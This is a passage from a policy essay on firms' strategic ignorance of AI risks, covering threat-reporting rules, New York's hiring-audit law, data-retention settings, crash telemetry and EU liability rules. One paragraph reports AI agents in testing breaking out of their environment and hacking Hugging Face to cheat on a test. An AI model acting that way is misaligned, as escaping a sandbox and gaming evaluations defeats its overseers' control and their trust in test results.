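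Reporting a user to the police is a bigger intrusion. The law professor Robert Diab argues against mandatory reporting in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, an article for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. People use chatbots to get help with crime novels, play out violent games and vent about people they dislike. Diab points out that even health professionals struggle to tell which threats are real, and they know much more about a patient's history and access to weapons than an AI company knows about a user's. If a company had to report threats, it would report many ambiguous ones to be safe, as banks do with transactions. Diab also expects users to stop confiding in chatbots if anything they write could lead to a police visit. That could also lead to deaths, if some of those users would have accepted a suggestion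 to get help.

Diab notes that the police in Tumbler Ridge already knew a lot about the shooter. They had gone to her home several times on mental health calls and had seized guns there, which they returned after the lawful owner petitioned for them. A report from OpenAI might therefore have changed nothing, and the plaintiffs will have to persuade a jury otherwise.

The same facts suggest that a weak signal could be useful to someone who holds the rest of the evidence. Suppose that one in 100 users flagged by a chatbot company is planning violence, and that such users are 50 times as likely as the other flagged users to have a police record of mental health crises and guns in the home. If a flagged user has such a record, the odds that they are planning violence rise from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of about one in three. Neither the company nor the police could have reached that figure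 alone. But the police would need to receive all 100 names to find it, and 99 of those people would have done nothing wrong.

### Canadian proposals to require reporting

After the shooting, Eby called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police. The federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. It would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). They would also have to be open about their thresholds for reporting in a crisis, and a new Digital Safety Commission could audit and fine them, as Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots* explains.

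According to Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34*, the bill leaves the hardest question, when a company should contact the police, to later regulations. In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code as well, to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026)). A few days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that fall, but it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new law (Karadeglija's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026)).

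A duty to report threats would not by itself require companies to look for them. It could work like the US rule on child abuse material, under which a company that never scans has almost nothing to report. A law that also required scanning would solve this problem but greatly reduce users' privacy. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research group, objects that companies would have to monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that fits poorly with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. It considers reporting a last resort and prefers rules on design and risk assessment that apply earlier.

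Some Canadians have suggested that companies report to an independent body of trained threat assessors instead of the police. Canada already does something similar for banks, which send suspicious transactions to a financial intelligence agency that decides what to pass on. Diab thinks such a body would pass fewer false alarms to the police but would still depend on companies scanning everyone's conversations. Diab prefers voluntary agreements like the one Canada reached with OpenAI. These would avoid punishing companies for looking for danger, but a company that would rather not look could decline to sign.

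The law professor Michael Geist also opposes lower thresholds for reporting, but he argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that they would encourage more corporate surveillance, while Lior fears the opposite. Both could be right, because a company may monitor users less if it must report only what it has seen, and more if it must also answer for what it missed. Geist would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it. He would require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and yearly totals of their disclosures to the authorities. Under that requirement, Canada's AI minister would not have had to summon OpenAI's executives to find out what their rules were. The requirement would do less about a company that reviews nothing, because that company could comply by publishing a one-line policy and truthfully reporting no disclosures.

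## Counts and surveys: which firms test their AI systems and keep records

Lawsuits and leaks have exposed the internal records of a few companies, usually after something went badly wrong. To learn what most companies do, researchers must rely mainly on what those companies choose to publish, which is often very little.

### What the largest companies say about AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of 200 companies for any recognition of AI risk. They took the 100 most valuable listed companies in the world as of December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. Software extracted passages containing any of 165 search terms, and a language model marked those in which the company recognized one of 24 kinds of AI risk. A human reviewer then checked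 the results for every company and every risk.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, give or take about eight percentage points. Each of the 100 smaller companies sampled represents nine in this estimate, so about 65 of them must have acknowledged none.

Among the 100 largest companies, 41% acknowledged that AI can discriminate, 35% that people can use it for weapons or cyberattacks, and 29% that it can help with fraud. Companies were no more likely to mention the risks that experts considered most severe than other risks. Of the 13 companies that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users.

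A company that says nothing about AI risks may still know a lot about them. It may keep its assessment private so that competitors can't use it, or it may have published something that the researchers missed. The researchers invited the companies to correct the record, but only 16 replied. Other companies may have had little to report, and disclosure was lowest in industries such as mining, construction and food manufacturing. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some action to reduce AI risks but only 68 named a risk, so at least three reported precautions without saying what they were guarding against.

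Acknowledging a risk doesn't prove that a company has looked for it, because a company can write in its annual report that AI may be biased without having tested anything. The study also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed when the researchers drew the sample.

Public documents rarely reveal what a company analyzes or what its lawyers advise, so they are of limited use for applying the four tests for strategic ignorance. But discrimination is the risk companies mention most, which suggests they don't avoid every subject that could lead to a lawsuit. A general warning about bias probably does a company little harm, while a figure showing that its own software favors men could do much more. A New York City law requires employers to publish figures of this kind.

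### New York City's law on hiring software

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless they have had the tools audited for bias and have notified candidates. An independent auditor must do the audit every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and explains it in a guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

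The main result is the impact ratio, which for a tool that selects candidates is

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though this is a rule of thumb. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply by publishing one far below 0.8.

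Few employers published audits or notices in the law's first months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University checked 391 employers in the fall of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Only 14 of the 267 employers with job openings in New York had posted an audit. Gerchick and colleagues kept searching until November 2024 and found 116 audits, many of them grouped in the same reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report, but the law does not cover all such software.

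We can't tell from these counts how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and one could stay outside the law by saying that its recruiters give the software's score and the interview equal weight.

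When an employer has posted no audit, an outsider cannot tell whether it is breaking the law or the law doesn't apply to it. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. If only 20 of the 267 employers hiring in New York used tools that the law covers, the 14 posted audits would mean that 70% of them complied. If 140 did, the rate would be only 10%. The researchers could not find out which was closer to the truth. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

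An employer that reaches this conclusion never has to learn its impact ratios, and may prefer not to know them. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published audit with low ratios would help the plaintiffs. *Null Compliance* suggests that lawyers may advise some employers that breaking the city's law is less risky than publishing such an audit.

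Some employers appear to have hidden bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, and possibly most, would fail that standard. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to post the audit. This is concealment rather than strategic ignorance, but it is evidence about motive. Posting a finished audit online costs almost nothing, so cost can't explain why these clients withheld theirs, and they probably feared lawsuits or bad publicity.

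A published audit can also hide a problem if many applicants did not state their sex or race. For example, a tool that selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women has an impact ratio of 0.9. If another 500 applicants did not state their sex, and all of them were women, of whom the tool selected 125, the true ratio would be about 0.77. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often conceal a ratio below 0.8 in this way. Some of these gaps are innocent, because applicants may have good reasons not to tell an employer their race.

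The city did not look very hard for problems either. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), the head of the department told the City Council in June 2025 that the department had received few complaints about the law, was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and had received no new resources for the work. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that firms complied, since applicants often don't know that software has scored them.

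In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department had found one problem in the audits posted by 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of those calls never reached the department. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department did not consistently ask the city's technology office for help deciding whether a tool fell under the law.

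Enforcement may now become stricter. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and promised to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Unlike rereading posted audits, a demonstration could help it check an employer's claim that the law doesn't apply. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the department also has more money, more staff, a new data analysis division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In the fall, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

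New York's employers do badly on one of the four tests. They already use the tools' scores to choose whom to hire, so they can't easily argue that analyzing the same scores for bias is too intrusive. They do better on the test based on written advice. DLA Piper suggests that employers have outside lawyers conduct a "privileged review" of their existing audits, which encourages them to look, though in a way that may keep the findings out of court. The timing of the law is hard to use as a test because nobody counted how many employers had private audits before 2023. However, one employer told the researchers that it uses automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. The law led it to give up the tools there rather than refuse to examine them.

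### Settings that leave the provider with no record

A company that rents an AI model can also choose how much of its data the provider keeps. In 2025, when businesses built products on OpenAI's models, OpenAI by default kept their inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to check for misuse. Approved customers could choose zero data retention, under which OpenAI did not store the text after the model responded. Anthropic offered a similar arrangement but kept the results of its safety classifiers.

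Other companies have designed systems that prevent them from reading users' requests. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The phone encrypts each request so that only approved software in a protected part of Apple's servers can read it, and that software keeps nothing after it replies. Apple publishes the software so that outside researchers can check how it works. WhatsApp announced a comparable system, Private Processing, in 2025. Lumo, a chatbot from the Swiss company Proton, offers weaker protection. It encrypts saved conversations so that Proton can't read them later, but its servers must process each message in readable form to answer it.

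These arrangements affect detection differently:

| Arrangement | What the provider can read | What detection is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for 30 days | The text, until it is deleted | Classifiers, searches and human review |
| Zero data retention | The text while the model replies | Classifiers can score the text, and the provider can keep the scores |
| Private processing | Nothing | A classifier inside the protected software can make the model refuse |
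| Encrypted storage | The text while the model replies | Classifiers can score new messages, but nobody at the provider can search old ones |

The privacy case for all of them is strong. Hospitals and law firms handle secrets that they may have no right to leave on another company's servers, and hackers can't steal a conversation that nobody stored. Private processing also protects users from curious employees and later changes in the company's policy.

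A bank that uses a model with zero data retention can still keep its own copy of every conversation with its chatbot, and the bank knows its customers much better than the model's developer does. But if the bank also keeps nothing and the chatbot gives thousands of customers bad advice, neither company can find out which customers received it. Each can truthfully say that it has no records, unless a law required one of them to keep logs.

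The revenue test works fairly well here. If a deployer cites privacy as its reason for not keeping conversations for safety checks but stores them to improve its sales, the excuse is weak. It is more believable if the deployer keeps them for neither purpose. It would also be suspicious if a company kept records for most of its products and chose zero retention only for the one that attracts complaints, although that product might also handle the most sensitive information.

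Saving money is a poor explanation for private processing, because a private service is harder to build than an ordinary one. The remaining motives are privacy and the wish to avoid knowledge, and both lead to the same design. The safeguards a company runs inside the protected system are better evidence of its motive. For example, a classifier there could make the model refuse to help with an attack without revealing to employees who made the request. A company that cared only about privacy would have little reason to leave this out. But even a well-meaning company would lose something important if it could not read its users' requests, because it could not warn a victim.

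### When a court wants the logs

Stored conversations can become evidence in cases unrelated to safety. *The New York Times* and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's logs to see whether it had reproduced their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to people outside the lawsuit. Its duty to keep saving new conversations ended that September.

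In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI argued that nearly all of them were irrelevant to the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Wang's order covered millions of people whom nobody had accused of anything, while the judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases has since ordered the release of one user's conversations.

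The order makes logs a burden even for a company whose logs would reveal no safety problems. The company has to store, search and anonymize the data, pay lawyers to argue about it, and explain to users why deleted conversations still exist. Customers with zero data retention were exempt from the order, since OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. After reading about the case, a company might reasonably choose that setting without wanting to avoid learning about danger. But it would be as unable to investigate a threat as a company that chose the setting for that purpose.

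OpenAI said that once the preservation duty ended, it returned to its usual practice of deleting most conversations within 30 days of a user's request. By the timing test, this counts slightly in its favor, because it did not respond to the order by keeping less than before. The evidence is weak, though, because shortening its retention period during a lawsuit would have looked terrible.

### Crash data from driver-assistance systems

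Carmakers face a similar choice, because a car can record a crash and send the data to its maker. Since June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required makers to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises. The order covers crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, and the duty to report begins when the maker receives notice of the crash from any source.

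Telemetry, which is data the car sends automatically, can alert the maker to a crash within minutes. A maker without it may hear about a crash only if a customer complains or a journalist calls. Suppose two makers each have 1,000 crashes that the order covers. If the first learns of 60% through telemetry and the second learns of 5% through complaints, the first will report 600 crashes and the second 50. The first maker's cars will look 12 times as dangerous as the second's, although they are equally safe.

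In NHTSA's first published figures, from June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 reported crashes, followed by Honda with 90 and Subaru with 10. NHTSA warned against using these numbers to compare makers, because the makers had different access to crash data and the figures were not adjusted for miles driven. Tesla's system may also have been more dangerous or more heavily used, and the counts alone aren't enough to separate these explanations.

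Even Tesla did not learn of many crashes. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot system in April 2024, it found that Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. Only about 18% of crashes reported to the police set off an airbag. Data could also fail to arrive if the car had no cellular connection or the crash broke its antenna.

The timing test suggests that the other makers' lack of data was mostly innocent. They were selling cars with little or no telemetry before the order existed, so they can't have left it out to avoid reporting. The cost of connected hardware may explain the omission. But the order gives them a reason not to add telemetry now. A maker that began collecting detailed driving data to improve its software, but excluded crashes from what its cars sent, would fail the revenue test badly.

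*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned data that a car did send. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Within minutes the car sent a package of crash data to Tesla and deleted its own copy. Tesla later told the plaintiffs that it could not find the data. Their expert recovered traces of the upload from the car's computer, and Tesla turned out to have had the file on its servers all along.

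Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not deliberately hidden anything. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found it one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The jury decided the case on Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings, so the verdict does not settle why the file went missing.

This was not strategic ignorance in the usual sense, because Tesla had designed its cars to collect the data. Its employees either searched badly or concealed what they had, and an outsider would need to read their messages to tell which. Another maker could conclude from the case that it is safer if its cars send no data. But records can also help a defendant. Tesla relied on evidence that the driver was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Without such records, it would have had more trouble blaming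 him.

### Separating motive from cost

In simple terms, a firm will look for a danger if

B > C + L

where B is what the firm gains by knowing, C is the cost of looking, and L is the extra liability it expects if it knows. Counting the firms that don't look reveals only that C and L together outweigh B. A small firm with a high C and a large firm with a high L look the same in a survey.

Researchers can learn more when one of these costs changes and the other does not. Employers who paid for a bias audit and then hid it had already spent C, so their decision to hide it is strong evidence about L. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 may offer a better way to study employers who never test. It covers automated hiring tools but does not require bias audits. According to Cunningham and Witt, courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge discrimination claims,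 so testing could reduce an employer's liability. The price of an audit should stay about the same. If employers in Connecticut then begin to test more than similar employers in neighboring states, fear of liability had probably kept some of them from testing.

The comparison would be imperfect because the same law requires employers to tell applicants about the tools, which could by itself make some employers more careful. Researchers would also need to count tests that employers keep private. They could start by asking auditors how many clients they have in each state.

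## Rules that penalize not looking

A rule that penalizes not looking adds a penalty, P, to the benefit side of the formula B > C + L, because a firm avoids the penalty by looking:

B + P > C + L

P is an expected cost, so it depends on the chance of getting caught. The chatbot company in the economic example saved $0.5 million by not testing. A $10 million fine would change its decision only if it expected more than a 5% chance of having to pay.

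### Duties to test

Chemical makers had reasons to avoid testing long before AI companies did. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner argued that US courts gave them "immunity for ignorance". A person who gets cancer decades after exposure to a chemical can't win a lawsuit without research showing that the chemical causes cancer. The maker is best placed to do that research, but it may also be the only party the research would hurt. When Wagner wrote, more than 80% of the chemicals on the market had no available toxicity research. She doubted that strict liability leads firms to learn as much as they should, because a victim who can't prove causation collects nothing under any liability rule.

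Some scientific questions can't yet be answered, such as exactly how a result in mice applies to people, while others are open only because nobody has paid for a test. Courts made victims bear both kinds of uncertainty. Wagner proposes making the manufacturer responsible for what a basic test could have settled. If a manufacturer had skipped a minimal set of tests, the victim would have to show only the lack of testing, a normal or foreseeable exposure to the product, and a serious harm that the product might have caused. The court would then presume that the product caused the harm unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. A manufacturer that had done those tests would face the ordinary rules.

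Under a similar rule for AI, a chatbot company that had never tested how its model responds to suicidal users would have to prove that the model did not contribute to a user's death. The missing evidence would then hurt the company that failed to collect it.

The main objection is that such a rule could keep useful products off the market. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so among 10 million typical American users of a chatbot, about 1,400 would do so even if the chatbot had no effect. If courts presumed that the chatbot had caused every death and awarded $5 million for each, the company would owe $7 billion a year. A small company might withdraw a chatbot that was doing more good than harm.

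Wagner answers that makers could easily afford to avoid the presumption. A basic laboratory screening test cost $2,000 to $4,000 per chemical. Testing all of the roughly 36,000 untested chemicals would have cost a little over $100 million, less than half the average cost of testing one new drug. Wagner would also give makers five to ten years to prepare, and suggests grants for small firms and a cap on damages.

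That answer is weaker for AI, which has no equivalent of a $3,000 screening test. A company can cheaply check how its chatbot answers a few thousand prompts, but this may reveal little about how months of conversation affect a lonely teenager. Wagner thought clear requirements had to come first, because otherwise courts would argue over what counted as enough testing. A duty to test would probably work best for AI if it began with narrow questions that have standard tests, such as whether hiring software selects men and women at different rates.

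A firm could evade the duty by designing tests that its product is likely to pass. Wagner accepts that industry research is often biased and suggests detailed test protocols and certified laboratories. A firm could also stop after one bad result, because the 1997 proposal does not require follow-up tests. Wagner (2004) adds that when the stakes are high, firms spend money to discredit public research that suggests they cause harm.

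The best evidence on whether such duties work comes from the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, which requires companies to register safety data before selling most chemicals in large quantities. By the last deadline, in 2018, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances, though German government scientists found that many of the files lacked required information. The EU's AI Act also requires testing. For example, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must try to make them misbehave and document the results.

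### Duties to log and monitor

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover all three stages at which a firm can avoid learning about risk. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, lending and education, as well as safety components in some regulated products. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Article 19 requires the provider, the Act's term for the developer, to keep the logs under its control. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyze performance data "actively and systematically" for as long as the system is in use.

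Article 26 covers deployers, such as an employer that buys software to rank job applicants. The employer must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the software, and monitor how it works. It must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose or another law requires it. If it has reason to think the software presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. An employer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher (for smaller firms, whichever is lower).

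A firm could still keep itself fairly ignorant while obeying these articles:

- *It could log very little.* Except for remote biometric identification, Article 12 sets out what the logs are for but does not list what they must contain. A log might show when the software ranked each applicant but leave out the information needed to check for bias.
- *It could delete the logs after six months.* That may be too soon for harms that build up slowly, such as a biased pattern of hiring.
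- *It could decide that the rules don't apply.* A provider can conclude that its system performs only a narrow procedural task and is therefore not high-risk, much as New York employers decide for themselves whether the city's hiring law covers them.

An ordinary chatbot is usually not high-risk under the Act, so these articles would not have required OpenAI to keep the Tumbler Ridge conversations. Privacy law can also shorten the six-month retention period. This is reasonable, but it gives a firm that would rather not keep logs a credible argument for keeping them for less time.

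Nobody knows yet how well these rules work, because an amendment in 2026 postponed them. They will apply to uses such as hiring and lending from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028. Experience in finance suggests that simple duties will be easier to enforce than demanding ones. US regulators have fined brokers for failing to keep messages without proving what the messages contained, while TD Bank's examiners took years to force it to improve its monitoring. An inspector can quickly see that logs are missing, but has to do much more work to find out whether a firm seriously analyzes them.

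### Holding missing evidence against the firm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It relies on injured people to sue. They must normally prove that a product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but in some situations the court will presume one or both.

Suppose a company sells an ambulance service an AI system that ranks emergency calls by urgency. A man having a stroke calls for help, the ambulance arrives an hour late, and he suffers permanent brain damage. He sues the company, but it designed the system to keep no logs, so nobody can tell how the system ranked his call.

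He first has to make his claim plausible, perhaps with a recording of the call and the time the ambulance left. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has. If the company had logs and refused to disclose them, the court would presume that the system was defective. But this company has no logs, and a court might reasonably decide that a company can't refuse to disclose something that never existed.

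The man has two other ways to get a presumption. The court must presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm he suffered, and the directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging. The AI Act treats systems that prioritize emergency calls as high-risk, so he should be able to use this presumption for systems sold from December 2, 2027. For a system sold earlier that year, he would need another law that required logs. Postponing the AI Act therefore also weakens the directive for almost a year.

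Otherwise, the man can argue that the system is so complex that proving the defect would be excessively difficult. The missing logs help him show the difficulty, but he must also show that a defect is likely, perhaps by finding other stroke patients who waited too long. If he shows both, the company may rebut the presumption, but without logs it will struggle to show that the system ranked his call correctly and a human dispatcher made the mistake.

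So the directive clearly penalizes a company that hides its logs, but it penalizes a company that never kept any only if the law required them or the victim has other evidence. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help a job applicant rejected by biased software. It also applies mainly to manufacturers, so the ambulance service would instead face an ordinary negligence claim under national law. The European Commission proposed similar help for victims in negligence cases involving AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

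US federal courts are more forgiving when electronic evidence is missing. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act only if a party lost information that it should have kept for a lawsuit it was facing or expecting. The court can tell jurors to presume that the information was unfavorable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. A court cannot use this rule against a company that has never kept logs and has no particular lawsuit in mind, because the company has not lost any information it had to keep.

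Much also depends on the judge. In the government's antitrust case, the judge did not punish Google for deleting chats. In a separate case brought by the game maker Epic, another judge told jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case, and the jury sided with Epic.

Older US cases come closer to penalizing a firm for failing to create evidence. In a 1970 California case that Wagner describes, a father and son drowned in a hotel pool and no one knew why. The hotel had no lifeguard, although a county inspector had warned it three times about breaking the safety code, and the court found for the family. A lifeguard might have saved them, and would also have been a witness. In another case, the chemical maker Alcolac had agreed with a state agency to install monitors on its smokestacks but never did. The court noted that because of the company's own misconduct,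 nobody knew which chemicals had reached the plaintiffs or in what amounts.

A plaintiff could compare an AI company without logs to a hotel without a lifeguard. The comparison is strongest if a law or an agreement required the logs, as the safety code required the lifeguard. No general US law requires a chatbot company to record its users' conversations, and many users would dislike such a law.

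### Reporting duties that start with discovery

Many laws require a firm to report a problem within a certain time of finding it. On their own, these laws give the firm another reason not to look, because the duty to report begins only once it finds a problem.

Suppose that a company's AI system causes 20 reportable incidents a year. Thorough monitoring would find 16 of them, while complaints alone would reveal four. If each report costs the company $0.5 million in legal fees and bad publicity, monitoring adds $6 million to its costs, before paying for the monitoring itself and not counting any harm it prevents. If the company were also fined $1 million for each of the 12 incidents it should have found but missed, monitoring would instead save it $6 million. But if the authorities heard about only half of those 12, the saving would disappear.

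Four laws start the clock in different ways:

| Law | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Separate duty to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Large developers must publish and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risks |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider or deployer becomes aware of a serious incident | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death, and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Providers must monitor their systems |
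| Colorado's 2024 law (repealed) | The deployer discovers that its system has caused discrimination | 90 days | Most deployers had to assess their systems' impact |
| Colorado's 2026 law | The deployer makes a decision that goes against someone | 30 days | None |

California's law requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident "within 15 days of discovering" it, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. The law's 24-hour deadline also begins with discovery (Mayer Brown, 2025). Such incidents include losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Even when a death is known, the developer's records may be the only evidence that a model contributed to it.

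In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. After this became public, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions that it had not noticed, according to *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026). Anthropic would have had nothing to disclose if it hadn't looked, but it did look and published the results, so companies do not always act on the incentive to stay ignorant. Slabe also cites a legal analysis that concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face attack.

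The EU rule is stronger mainly because Article 72 separately requires the provider to monitor its system, so a provider that avoids becoming aware of incidents will often break that article. Article 73 also requires a provider to report a death as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. The EU's phrase "becomes aware" is not much stricter than "discovering".

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required companies to look for discrimination by their AI systems and report it, but the legislature repealed and replaced the law before it took effect. The original act required a deployer that "discovers" its system has caused discrimination to notify the state attorney general within 90 days (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). Developers had a similar duty to disclose known risks of discrimination, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The replacement dropped these notices and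 the required risk assessments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The state therefore removed the requirement to look for discrimination along with one reason to avoid looking, the duty to report what was found.

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), has a better trigger for its remaining notices. When an automated system materially influences a decision to turn someone down for a job, a loan or another important service, the deployer must explain the system's role within 30 days. The person can then ask for a human to review the decision, as far as is commercially reasonable. The deployer can't use ignorance to avoid the notice, because it knows whom it rejected. But reviewing one application can't reveal that the software rejects women more often than equally qualified men.

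Other parts of the law still favor firms that know less. Developers must tell deployers about a system's "known" risks and limitations, so a developer that never tested for bias has less to disclose. Deployers must keep records for three years, but only those reasonably necessary to show that they complied, such as the software's version number. A firm usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general sues, but it can lose that chance if it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

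Enforcement will probably be light at first. The legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for the first year and assumed it would need less than half of one extra employee. The attorney general has said enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Jordan Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this statement doesn't bind the attorney general, and wants a formal grace period. For strategic ignorance, the bigger problem is the word "intentional", because a firm that never examined its system can more easily deny intent. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but LawFuel reported in June that the state had agreed not to enforce it until 14 days after a court rules on the AI company xAI's request to block the law.

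Lawmakers could easily fix the wording of these laws by starting the reporting period when a firm discovers an incident or when reasonable monitoring would have revealed it. Banks already work under a similar standard, because they must report transactions they have "reason to suspect". It would be harder to decide what reasonable monitoring would have found.

### The duty of directors to monitor

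Directors can also be personally liable for failing to monitor their company. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, the duty to monitor comes from *Caremark* (1996), which the state's supreme court adopted in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Petrin (2026) explains in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* that directors are liable only if they "utterly" fail to set up a system of controls or "consciously" fail to monitor it. No court has yet tested how this standard applies to AI.

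The two best-known cases suggest what a board would have to do. *Stone* concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in penalties after failing to report suspicious transactions. Its directors won because the bank had a reasonable reporting system, even though the system had failed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the court let a case proceed against the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after a listeria outbreak killed three people. Food safety was the company's most important risk, but the board had no committee for it and no regular way of hearing about it. The judges drew inferences against the directors from what was missing from the board's minutes.

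A chatbot company's board that never asks about harm to users would closely resemble Blue Bell's. The comparison wouldn't apply to a shoe store that uses a chatbot to handle returns, because the chatbot isn't central to its business. Petrin also argues that harms already in the courts put directors on notice. After 41 lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge, directors of other chatbot companies would find it hard to claim they were unaware of the danger of violence.

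A board can meet much of this duty by creating a safety committee that reads a short report every quarter. After that, a plaintiff must show that the directors consciously ignored warnings, so the directors may be safer if the reports contain few of them. The duty therefore gives boards more reason to set up monitoring than to make it effective. It also depends on shareholders to sue, and a company owned by its founders has few shareholders who would.

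These lawsuits can be expensive if courts don't dismiss them early. In 2021 Boeing's directors agreed to a $237.5 million settlement of claims that they had failed to monitor the safety of the 737 Max, after two of the planes crashed and killed 346 people. But insurers paid, which weakens the threat to individual directors, and the money went to Boeing rather than to the victims' families.

### A crime of failing to prevent AI harm

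In August 2026, Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge, proposed a new crime for AI companies. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a certain threshold and that the company had developed and deployed the system, including for internal use. They would not have to prove that anyone at the company knew of the danger. The company would escape conviction if it proved it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the harm.

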